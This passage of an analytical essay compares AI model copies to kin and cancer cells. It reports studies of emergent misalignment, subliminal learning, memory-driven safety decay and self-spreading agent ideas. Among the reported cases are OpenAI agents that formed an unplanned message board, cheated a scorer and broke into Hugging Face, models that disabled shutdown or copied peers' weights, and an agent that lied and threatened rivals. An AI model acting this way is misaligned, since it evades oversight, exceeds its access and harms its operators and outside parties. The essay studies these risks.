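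They put o3-mini and GPT-5-mini in the same group as o3, but the evidence for o3-mini is weaker. Only 0.1% of its notes contained that kind of language, and it did much *worse* when the system made the requests. It also failed to submit about four in ten of the tasks that it had the information to finish. Withholding doesn't explain that, and the flood of automatic requests may have distracted it. (The study's figures for how often models answered requests are hard to use, because it gives both 95% and 71% for the same o3-mini runs.)

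o3's failure looks especially odd under Hamilton's rule. A copy lost nothing by helping, so the rule favoured helping at any *r* above zero. The instruction to maximise total revenue should have made each copy value the others' revenue as much as its own, which means an *r* of 1. Many of o3's copies bargained as if *r* were close to zero. A company can tell its copies to share a goal, as an earlier section suggested, but it also has to check that they act on it.

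Small changes to the game helped. When Yadav and colleagues paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, o3 completed 100 tasks instead of 34. When they spelled out the best policy, GPT-5-mini went from 79 to 157. They also tried hiding public system messages, each copy's own past notes and the other copies' revenue. GPT-4.1-mini then completed 25 tasks instead of 12, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 132 to 112, though its results varied so much between runs that the fall may be due to chance.

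The study has some of the same gaps as Anthropic's. The players appeared in the prompt as "agent_1", "agent_2" and so on, with no mention that they were copies, and no team mixed different models. Yadav and colleagues tested eight models, all now old. They found no correlation between a model's general ability and its team's score, but eight models are too few to rule one out.

Newer models can also fail to share what they know even when they aren't bargaining. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. It gave all four agents the facts that favored the wrong option, but gave each fact that favored the right option to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Research has found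 the same pattern in groups of people, who keep discussing what everyone already knows and either don't mention what only they know or don't press it once the group seems to agree.

### Defection or loyalty?

An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. Identical twins who are lawyers on opposite sides of a lawsuit aren't traitors for trying to win. The three copies in Anthropic's experiment also had different principals, or at least different orders. Nobody had told them that they belonged to a group they could defect from.

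Loyalty explains why the copies wanted different outcomes, but it doesn't justify their methods. Someone who asks for a program in Rust probably doesn't want an agent to lock colleagues out of their accounts or leave the program unusable. All three users presumably depended on the shared machine. A copy that damaged it to get its own way was therefore defecting against the people who used it, even if it owed the other copies nothing.

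The copies of o3 didn't have this excuse, because they all worked for one company and had the same instruction. Whether they defected depends on what counts as a gain. Withholding information brought them no direct revenue, but their notes suggest they hoped to trade it for something they needed. They were attempting to defect, and the whole team did badly as a result.

Copies with different principals will often meet by accident. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies programmers who each hand a task to their own coding agent. The agents may not know about one another, even when their changes have to work together. *SCARCE* (2026) makes coding agents with private deadlines and budgets negotiate for time on one shared machine, much like the writing and testing agents' dispute over an hour of computing time. The paper presents this as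 the first known study in which coding agents with separate goals repeatedly negotiate over a scarce resource and use what they learn in later negotiations.

Agents can get in one another's way even when they have the same goal. When Anthropic asked groups of 80 agents to build a game together, copies of Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 sets of changes to the code and copies of Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few of these became part of the game. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents had a high rate of accepted changes while also working a lot on shared files.

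A company can often settle a conflict between its own agents by telling them about one another and whose instructions take priority. It can't do that when the copies work for different people with opposed interests. The car buyer from the earlier example would trust her copy less if it treated the seller's copy as kin and gave way to it.

Developers therefore need to train copies to be loyal without making them ruthless. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, explains that an agent should keep to its assigned task when a group of other agents wants it to do something else, but one that clings to its task too hard may start a turf war. Training an agent to resist exploitation could also make it harder for people to redirect. In Anderson's example from Vending Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents compete in business, Claude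 lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents and partly to training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8.

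## Can memory or fine-tuning turn a copy into the equivalent of a cancer cell?

A cancer cell passes its defect on to its daughter cells, but a copy's conflict over instructions normally ends with the session. Once Anthropic deletes the copy that fought for Rust, the next copy starts from the same weights, with no record of the fight.

A cell gives rise to a cancer only if it differs from its neighbours in a way that its daughters inherit, the difference makes its line multiply faster, and the growth of that line harms the body. The patches of mutant cells in an older person's cheek meet the first two conditions but mostly do no harm. A mutation that cripples its cell doesn't meet the second, because the line dies out.

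A heritable difference among copies of a model is anything that a new copy receives and most other copies lack. Copies that carry it multiply if they make up a growing share of the copies a company runs. The harm is to the team's work or the people the work is for.

### What a copy can pass on

A bad context disappears when the session ends, unless someone writes it down or the copy includes part of it in the instructions for a helper it starts. Memory and fine-tuned weights persist after the session, and running copies can also send each other their notes.

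| Source of difference | Does a new copy receive it? | Could its carriers become more common? | Could it harm the whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Only if a copy or a person passes it on | Hardly, within one session | Yes |
| Memory | Yes, if it reads the same notes | Yes, if other copies adopt the notes or the company reuses them | Yes |
| Fine-tuned weights | Yes, exactly | Only if someone runs more copies of that version | Yes |

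A company that fine-tunes a model may replace all its copies at once. If the new weights are faulty, every copy has the fault and no line of copies outgrows another, so the fault is more like an inherited disease than a cancer. It may still be the worse problem. Anderson argues that misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts is more dangerous when many agents fail in the same way.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

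In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that had a security hole in it. The model then gave harmful and toxic answers to general questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, and a version of the work appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) recounts two controls that narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. So the flawed code alone was not enough, and it mattered that the model gave it to someone who hadn't asked for it.

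*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect without code, in GPT-4o trained on wrong answers in health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other fields, with 6,000 questions in each. All of these sets misaligned the model more than the insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, so a company that only skims its training data could miss the more harmful errors.

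Fine-tuning can make misaligned answers common. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the small open model OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 9, and scores below 3 counted as misaligned. The model trained on career advice gave misaligned answers most often to questions about safety and harm, but it also gave some to questions about everyday relationships.

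Giordani thinks this kind of fine-tuning wears away the training that made a model helpful and safe, letting the raw model's behaviour return, instead of adding something new. He compared three versions of one Qwen model: the raw model, the version its developer had trained to be helpful and safe, and that version after further training on insecure code. He measured how likely each was to produce a particular harmful answer, a wish to kill dangerous humans. The helpful version was very unlikely to produce it, while the other two were much more likely to, with similar probabilities. Giordani says his analysis of the learning signals doesn't prove his explanation.

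If he is right, the resemblance to cancer is closer than it first looks. *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence* (2025) describes a cancer cell as one whose goals have shrunk to those of its single-celled ancestors. Every healthy cell descends from those same ancestors, just as every well-behaved copy runs on weights that began as a raw model's.

Fine-tuning can therefore produce a harmful heritable difference. But nothing in these experiments made the misaligned version more common. The researchers chose how many copies to run, and a company that noticed toxic answers would presumably stop running that version.

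### Faults that pass through unrelated data

A fault can also spread from one model to another without anyone copying the weights. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model could pick up another model's trait by training on that model's outputs, even when the outputs never mentioned the trait, provided both had the same base model. They called this *subliminal learning*.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with animals in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal, such as wolves, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out replies that contained anything but numbers, fine-tuned a "student" on 10,000 of the rest, and asked the student about its favourite animal. In the best case with the model's default prompt, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

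A short calculation shows why a common starting point could matter. Suppose the teacher is a fine-tuned copy whose weights differ from the original's by a small change δ, and the student still has the original weights. On any given input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *J*δ, where *J* records how much each output moves when each weight moves. One small step of training the student to match the teacher changes the student's weights by

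η*J*ᵀ*J*δ

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is η|*J*δ|², which can't be negative. So the student moves at least partly in the direction that the teacher moved, whatever the input was, unless the change made no difference to the output at all. The argument fails for a student with different starting weights, because the same *J* no longer describes both models.

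This covers only one small step and doesn't predict which of the teacher's traits will transfer. It also doesn't apply directly to Nief and colleagues' teacher, whose preference for wolves came from a prompt rather than a change to its weights.

Their results suggest that the channel is unreliable. They trained the student with LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them. The trait transferred when that addition was a suitable size, faded when it was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. The trait also depended on the prompt. The student that mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time under its usual prompt did so only 12.9% of the time with no prompt. When they used a different prompt in both training and testing, the share reached 97.9%. A company that tested such a student under the wrong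 prompt could easily miss the trait.

A healthy cell doesn't acquire its neighbour's mutation by sharing its genome, but a fault can pass between copies of a model because they share weights. If the company trains next month's testing agent on text from a faulty writing agent, the new agent could pick up the fault through the same shared base that was supposed to make them cooperate, even after someone had removed every visible trace of the fault from the text.

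### Notes that change behaviour

A copy's behaviour can also change without training, because it acts on what it has written down. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work on ordinary programming problems for three rounds and write notes summarising what it had learned. They then asked it to write harmful code. With the same weights, the agent refused 99.4% of these requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

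Such a change can come suddenly. In a simulated customer service job, Shao and colleagues tested an agent after every ten rounds of work. It behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then collapsed at the sixtieth. In between, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and had concluded that refunds earn high ratings. One event left a lasting change in how it treated every later customer, much as one day without a Polycomb protein left a lasting change in the fly's cells. (There were only ten test questions each time, so the exact moment shouldn't carry much weight.)

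Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 histories in which some shortcut had worked well, then gave each to seven leading models of 2025 along with a case where the shortcut would hurt someone. The best-known models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases. Without the history, none of them took it. Since the researchers wrote the histories to mislead, these figures measure how easily notes can mislead a model, not how often they will.

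The notes don't need to be misleading to cause harm, though. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) filled agents' memories with routine office work and looked for harm such as giving one patient's details to another. On real emails from the energy company Enron, even agents without memory made more mistakes as the months went by, because the emails became more sensitive. Counting mistakes over time would therefore have been misleading. Instead, the team froze the memory at various stages and asked the agent the same questions each time, with and without the memory. They counted a violation only if the agent committed it with memory and not without.

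The violation rate on simulated office work reached roughly 30 to 50% with memory designs that search widely through old records, but mostly stayed between 10 and 20% with a design that kept to recent ones. The team had picked questions likely to cause trouble, so these rates are inflated, but randomly chosen questions showed the same upward trend. Shuffling the records didn't remove the trend, which suggests that the amount of material matters more than its order.

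Newer models were also affected. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave agents running on three Claude 4.x models and GPT-5.4 up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless notes from software work. In every combination of model and agent software, the agents exposed passwords and similar secrets more often as the notes got longer. Claude Opus 4.6 worsened the least. No agent ever flagged its actions as unsafe.

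Even a true note can do harm if a copy applies it to a task where it is irrelevant. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored preferences such as impatience or a dislike of spending, then gave models tasks to which these were irrelevant. All eight models tested chose worse tool settings, in 38 to 83% of cases compared with 5 to 12% when the stored notes were neutral. The scenarios were again designed to provoke this error.

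Telling Shao and colleagues' coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, partly restored its refusal rate, raising it from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original level.

### What makes one variant more common?

A note that leads an agent to hand out refunds costs the company money. The note is comparable to a cancer only if something also increases the number of agents that have it.

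Users could turn a copy into something like a cancer cell by rewarding the wrong behaviour. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) simulated users who praised risky shortcuts and complained about safe answers that had drawbacks for them. The agents began with a mixture of sound and misleading notes and added their own answers over three rounds. On tasks that involved tools, DeepSeek V3.2's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 75.9% in the first round to 84.3% in the third without the biased feedback, and from 73.5% to 94.0% with it. Several models got no worse on simple questions without the biased feedback, so accumulating notes was not always enough to make a model less safe. Xie and colleagues call the feedback selection pressure, but it only changed what each agent remembered and didn't lead anyone to run more copies of the worst agents.

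A company could easily supply the missing step. Suppose it runs a hundred customer service agents, each with its own memory, and one learns that refunds earn high ratings. At the end of the month, the company finds that this agent has the highest ratings and copies its notes to the other ninety-nine. The note about refunds now meets all three conditions, since it is heritable, has become common because of its effect on ratings, and costs the company money. Shao and colleagues observed such a note and its high rating, but they didn't copy the memory to other agents.

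This could happen without people if agents start other agents. In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) imagines coding agents that start helpers, which inherit and revise the agents' working notes. Variants that start more helpers would then become more common, though he considers it uncertain when such evolution will occur.

Finally, copies can pick up notes from one another. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) deliberately developed ideas that lead an agent to write them into its memory and pass them on. In one experiment, one agent with such an idea joined five others on a coding project. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash sometimes came to believe that AI should dominate people, dropped their tasks and recorded the new purpose in their memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not adopt this belief, but harmless ideas spread among agents on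 every model.

This comes closest to meeting all three conditions. The idea survived in memory, its carriers became more common, and the project suffered. But researchers had designed the idea to spread, and its carriers increased by converting other agents, not by producing new ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked through the records of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts at such spread but no evidence that any had succeeded on a large scale.

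### One note among 1,000 copies

In another experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues had agents meet in pairs and cleared their contexts after each meeting, so an idea could last only in files. The first carrier passed the idea on in 61% of meetings. Later carriers passed it on in 55% of meetings if they had saved it in a file that the software adds to the agent's instructions at every startup. If they had saved it in an ordinary file, the rate was 17%, mostly because they didn't bring it up.

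Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies and one of them has a harmful note. Each day every carrier meets one other copy at random, and a copy without the note adopts it with probability *p*. If *n* copies have the note today, the number of new carriers tomorrow is roughly

*pn*(1 − *n*/1000)

With *p* at 55%, about 9 copies carry the note on day 5, 76 on day 10, 480 on day 15 and 960 on day 20. With *p* at 17%, the note takes until day 44 to reach half the copies. The slow start makes the note hard to find. Even with *p* at 55%, a company that inspects ten copies at random on day 10 would miss it about 45% of the time.

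These figures assume that no copy ever loses the note. If carriers lose it after a certain number of meetings, it spreads only if that number is greater than 1/*p*. After five meetings, a carrier has passed the note to 2.75 others on average at the higher rate, so it still spreads early on. At the lower rate it has passed it to 0.85, and the note dies out. (Resetting copies works in the same way.)

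*p* also depends on the agents. Adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions brought *p* close to zero, and agents with a task were harder to convert than idle ones. But GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in these pairwise meetings, so greater ability didn't guarantee resistance.

An idea can spread without its harmful part. As agents retold some of the beliefs in their own words, the original message became blander but spread just as fast. Selection favours whatever gets an agent to pass the note on, so the harmful part survives only if it helps the note spread or at least doesn't hinder it. A note that lost its harmful part but kept spreading would resemble the mutant patches in the cheek.

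The arithmetic is different if carriers multiply by starting successors. Suppose the company still keeps 1,000 copies running, each copy hands its notes to the copies it starts, and carriers of the note start 10% more successors than the others. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1 to 999 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, so carriers become the majority after 73 rounds, or about three days if a round takes an hour. The driver mutation in an earlier section, with a much smaller advantage and slower divisions, took 43 years to produce a tumour. But if the number of successors varies at random around its average, a note that begins in a single copy disappears by chance about four times in five.

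### Who has compared AI copies to cancer?

Several writers on AI have used the comparison, but they mean different things by it. The forum post *thought cancer in autonomous swarms* predicts that "thought cancers" will arise among machines that build other machines, even if their designers have aligned them well. It argues that more than 200 million years of evolution have not given animals an immune system that can eliminate cancer. That is a fair reason to doubt that safety can be perfect, but most animals hold cancer off long enough to reproduce, and we can infer little about how often machines will fail from how long animals have been evolving defenses against cancer.

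A comment on another post, *Unaligned stable loops emerge at scale*, uses "AGI cancer" for patterns that copy themselves inside a company's agents and consume its computing budget. The commenter says the agents stop when the money runs out. This gives the company an advantage over a body, which feeds a tumour for as long as the patient lives. A reply points out that the company may not notice the patterns if they also produce some useful work. For example, it might not notice a problem with the refund agent, because the agent's ratings are excellent.

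*Cancermorphic Computing* argues against the whole comparison, saying that robots and computers can't yet have cancer-like breakdowns because their parts are passive and have no significant agendas of their own. This is convincing for a processor or a hard disk, but less so for a team of agents, since each agent pursues a task. Three copies of one model fought over a program for this reason. A better objection is that a company that fine-tunes a model can keep the old weights and compare them with the new ones. It can't rely on this method for memory, which changes every day during ordinary work.

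Another difference is that cancer spreads from a cell to its descendants. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) notes that agents without a common ancestor can pick up strategies and persuasive views through text, code and files. A harmful note would therefore spread among 1,000 copies more like an epidemic. Deleting every descendant of the first carrier would miss the other copies that had adopted it.

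*Norms at a Price* (2026) uses cancer differently, drawing on the biologist Levin's idea that cancer cells pursue goals on a smaller scale than other cells because their ties to the rest of the body have weakened, not because they are more selfish. It argues that ties between agents also weaken as their population grows, because they observe one another less. But its main example suggests the opposite, since some of the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 put their own tasks at risk for the sake of the group.

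## Have copies helped one another without being told to?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together for days, although nobody had told them to and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, and some gave up their own chance of success to get information for the others. This is the strongest case so far of copies behaving like kin. But they might also have helped because OpenAI had trained them to work in teams, because other agents talked them into it, or because they thought they had nothing left to lose.

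### A message board nobody planned

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, because the flaw doesn't let anyone reach the string. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one noticed that it could leave short messages where other agents would find them, and asked for ideas.

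According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this message board over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 700 of the agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95% of these agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

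Each agent had an indexical goal, to pass its own task, but one agent's success didn't prevent another's. A trick that fooled the automatic scorer would work for all of them, so an agent had a selfish reason to join the hundreds already looking for one. In Anthropic's experiment with three copies and one program, by contrast, only one copy could get the language its user wanted.

METR had a model sort the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the sorting in detail:

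| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

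Self-interest doesn't explain everything, though. Agents mostly shared their discoveries freely, with no clear benefit to their own tasks, and very rarely made explicit trades. METR also noticed no free-riding, such as an agent working only on its own task while steering others towards work it could use. These agents shared information without being instructed to cooperate, whereas the copies of o3 in Yadav and colleagues' game were instructed to cooperate and still withheld information they could have sent at no loss to themselves.

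### Agents that gave up their runs

Some experiments required an agent to risk its own task. For example, the scorer ran after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down, so no agent could watch it. An agent called 49903 suggested leaving behind a small program that would report to the board when the scorer ran. An agent that did this risked failing its task if the program malfunctioned, and would already have shut down before it could use the result. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it almost at once. One of them reasoned that the results were "not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add."

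Other volunteers tried to disable the program they were supposed to break into, hoping the system would replace it with an easier one. If the system didn't, they had almost no chance of finishing. One organiser told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

Several runs seem to have ended this way. One agent agreed to try something that might crash its system, announced the test and never reported back. Its record stops right after the attempt, and within minutes other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it. On the evening of 9 July, an agent called off a different experiment because all the volunteers had fallen silent. METR found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the experiment was called off, more than in any other five minutes of the surrounding 16 hours, but it couldn't confirm that the experiment had stopped them.

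Many of the later volunteers needed persuading. The board's main coordinator assigned some agents to recruit others that had little budget left. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run one of the risky tests, then tried to put it off by two hours. Another agent told it to keep its promise, saying that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. In its recorded reasoning, KAM1196A wrote "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but decided that fairness and the value to the others mattered more. It appears to have run the test, although METR isn't certain.

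A second agent still had a very large budget and worried that ending its run would forfeit its chance. Others urged it to end the run anyway, and it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

49903 had planned to leave a more ambitious version of its reporting program behind, but deleted it minutes before submitting to protect its own run. It already had an answer it thought would probably pass, and it estimated the risk of spoiling its submission at perhaps more than 20%.

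The agents didn't fully trust one another, either. They overwrote one another's work, and one complained, in METR's paraphrase, that somebody "reckless or malign" had changed its files. Another pointed out that anyone could post under any name. After a case of mistaken identity on 13 July, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. A copy can't tell from a message alone whether it came from the copy it has been working with or from another with the same weights.

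### Refusals and vetoes

Very few agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Many noted that it went beyond their assigned task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles the conformity that De Marzo and colleagues measured, except that these agents were acting and not just stating opinions.

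One agent declined altogether because it judged that another agent's activity was malicious. A second found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to on ethical grounds, but it kept using its unauthorized access.

The agents also used the board to stop one plan. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the others for consent. Another agent vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The vetoing agent's name suggests that it had itself helped the agents get into Hugging Face. Vetoes were a weak safeguard, though. Another agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, received none and went ahead.

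METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 agent records for any attempt to alert a person, and found between three and six agents that considered it but none that did it. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task or saw no easy way to do it, and others took their concerns to the board as if it were the proper authority. The agents were therefore fairly trustworthy in the first sense, since they mostly worked for one another's benefit, but not in the second, because that cooperation turned them against the company running them and an outside company.

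### How good is the evidence?

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and most of the records were far too long for them to read in full. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the model's summaries may be too charitable to the agents and may overstate how impressive their coordination was. OpenAI allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of raw reasoning, so many of the published thoughts are paraphrases.

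The messages are better evidence. The investigators sampled 100 and matched 99 to an agent whose record they had. There is little doubt that the agents asked for sacrifices and agreed to make them, but METR does not report how many did so, and a model's written reasoning may not be what caused its actions.

The investigators couldn't run the internal model either, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. So they couldn't test whether one of its copies would still give up its run when the other agents on the board came from another model. How the behaviour arose in training was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

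### Training, persuasion and imitation

OpenAI reports that it trained the internal model for "persistence and multiagent collaboration", among other abilities. The training also overlapped with an earlier, equally unplanned message board. On 12 May, for example, an agent in a training run left a note asking any agent that found a certain file to upload it. By July, the model may have been repeating what had worked before.

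Whether the model also learned to write notes that helped only other agents would depend on whether OpenAI scored the agents individually or together. OpenAI removed some details of the model's training from METR's report, so outsiders can't tell how much of the agents' help to one another came from training.

OpenAI searched for agents that had used the board and found 1,074 running on the internal model and 122 on GPT-5.6 Sol. If 5% of the 700 attackers were copies of Sol, then 35 agents, or 29% of Sol's copies on the board, joined the attack, compared with 62% of the internal model's copies. These figures are rounded, and Sol's agents may have run at different times. We would expect such a gap if the internal model's training had made it more inclined to join in, but also if agents preferred to help their own copies, because a Sol agent had far fewer copies to help.

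In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Tel Aviv University sociology researcher Or Rubin gives three possible explanations. The first is team training. The second is that developers train models to be agreeable, which makes them give in to pressure. The third is that models learn from human writing full of solidarity and self-sacrifice. He stresses that all three are hypotheses.

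Pressure could explain why the two agents that hesitated eventually agreed. It doesn't explain the first volunteers for the reporting program, who began soon after 49903 proposed it and before the coordinator had sent out any recruiters for that project. It also doesn't explain the recruiters' own behaviour. A recruiter stood to gain from whatever a volunteer found out without making the volunteer's sacrifice, so a perfectly selfish agent could have sent the same messages. If a copy gives up its run because another copy talked it into doing so, that shows it is easy to persuade, which is less reassuring than if it cared about the other copy.

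The agents' language clearly shows the influence of human writing. They kept promises, worried about fairness and apologised to the board for false alarms. But people also write a great deal about bargaining and betrayal, and o3, whose copies treated information as a "bargaining chip", had presumably learned from much the same kind of text. Imitation can more easily explain why a sacrifice took a familiar human form than why it happened in some cases and not others.

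### When a sacrifice costs almost nothing

The agents that gave up their runs often believed they had already failed. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how to calculate the hidden string for any task. But they thought the scorer would read their records and reject a string obtained this way. They called an agent that had seen its own string too early "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to fail it whatever it did next.

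Hamilton's rule shows how much difference this belief makes. Let *q* be the chance that an agent thinks it still has of passing. If it gives up its run, the cost *c* is *q*. Suppose that its experiment might help *N* other agents and would raise each one's chance of passing by *d*. The total benefit *b* is then *Nd*, and the sacrifice is worthwhile to the agent if

*rNd* > *q*

where *r* is how much it counts another agent's pass relative to its own. Say the experiment has one chance in a hundred of producing a trick that rescues 300 agents. Then *Nd* is 3. An agent with a 60% chance of passing should go ahead only if *r* is above 0.2. If it thinks its chance is 1%, an *r* of just over 0.003 is enough, and if its chance is zero, any *r* above zero will do.

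We can therefore infer very little from a poisoned agent's sacrifice about how much it valued the others. It might have valued their success as much as its own, or only one three-hundredth as much. Similarly, an aphid soldier never breeds, so it loses no offspring by dying for its sisters. But we can measure how closely the aphids are related, whereas for the agents *r* is what we want to find out.

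The most informative agents are those that thought they still had a good chance of passing, and METR describes only one of them closely. Agent 49903 believed its answer would probably pass, and it protected its run. If it had valued the others as much as itself, even a one in a thousand chance of rescuing 300 agents would have been worth 0.3 expected passes, more than the risk of about 0.2 that worried it. Its *r* may have been low, or it may have thought the experiment would teach the others nothing new, since it considered the existing evidence good enough.

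The poisoned agents misjudged what they were giving up. OpenAI's scorer didn't read their records, so any agent could have passed by submitting the string it had calculated. An agent that wrecked its own run gave up an almost certain pass to look for a trick that nobody needed. The true *c* was close to 1 and the true *b* was zero, so under the rule the sacrifice wasn't worth making even between clones. Concern for one another would only have made this mistake more harmful. Agents with the same weights are likely to misread the same test description in the same way, and here they also passed the mistake on to newcomers in their notes.

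### Kin, or any peer?

In the reasoning METR quotes, no agent gives shared weights as a reason to help. The agents wrote about "peers", the "team" and the "collective". When they called one another "exact duplicates", they meant they had the same task. The agent that founded the board, for instance, handed all its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. Most names on the board came from the agents' tasks, so a reader could often tell what another agent was working on, but not which model it ran on.

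About nine in ten agents on the board were copies of the internal model, so even indiscriminate help would have gone mostly to copies. METR doesn't report how often agents helped copies of their own model compared with the other model, so the incident doesn't show whether they favored kin or were willing to help any agent.

Shared weights may still have made cooperation easier. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because the sender and the reader were the same or similar models doing similar work. If so, this would support the first premise of the kinship argument, that copies have the same dispositions, but it wouldn't show that they have the same interests.

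Experiments on *peer preservation*, in which one model protects another from being shut down, suggest that models also help models that aren't copies of them. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a study by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, who tested seven models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Each played an agent at an imaginary AI company that had to grade another model's work or manage the files that held that model's weights. If the agent did the job properly, the other model would be shut down. The instructions never asked the agent to prevent this.

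All seven models protected their peers at significant rates. Some raised a failing peer's scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the peer's weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the peer, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97% of trials. Some models cheated on the grading only when they thought nobody was watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended instead to refuse the task openly and argue that its peer deserved an appeal.

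The models protected trusted partners much more than uncooperative peers, although all seven gave the uncooperative ones some protection. This looks more like loyalty or reciprocity than kinship. A clone is just as closely related after a quarrel as before it, so relatedness alone gives no reason to treat it differently. A stronger test would compare how a model treats a peer running on its own weights with how it treats one running on another model's, given the same history with each. Kahn reports no such comparison, so we can't tell from the study whether copies receive special treatment.

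It is also unclear what the models were protecting. The researchers suggest that the models may have been playing a role, repeating patterns from their training data or overgeneralising a rule against causing harm, and they don't rule out a real preference for keeping models running. Dawn Song, who led the study, told Kahn that her team doesn't know which explanation is right. The team hadn't yet tested whether the same models would cheat to save a human employee's job. If they would, the behaviour would have little to do with AI peers, let alone copies.

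The wording of the test may also have affected the results. Google DeepMind found that models in earlier experiments schemed to avoid their own shutdown largely because the prompts stressed the importance of achieving a goal. Without that language, the behaviour almost disappeared. Song says her prompts contained nothing of the kind. Her team also ran the weight-copying test with software that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied the weights frequently. The result is therefore less likely to be an effect of the test software, though the threatened shutdown was still invented.

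Models also protected themselves more when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in an average of 31% of trials when it knew of a peer, compared with 1% when it didn't. Kahn reports that one reason Gemini 3 Flash gave was that its shutdown would leave the peer without a partner. Adding a second agent to watch the first might therefore make both harder to switch off.

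### Answers on a public wiki

In September 2026, outside researchers reported about 18,000 posts that AI agents had left on a little-used German wiki between May and early July. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and nearly all their edits came from computers in a Microsoft data service that OpenAI uses. The researchers think these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face.

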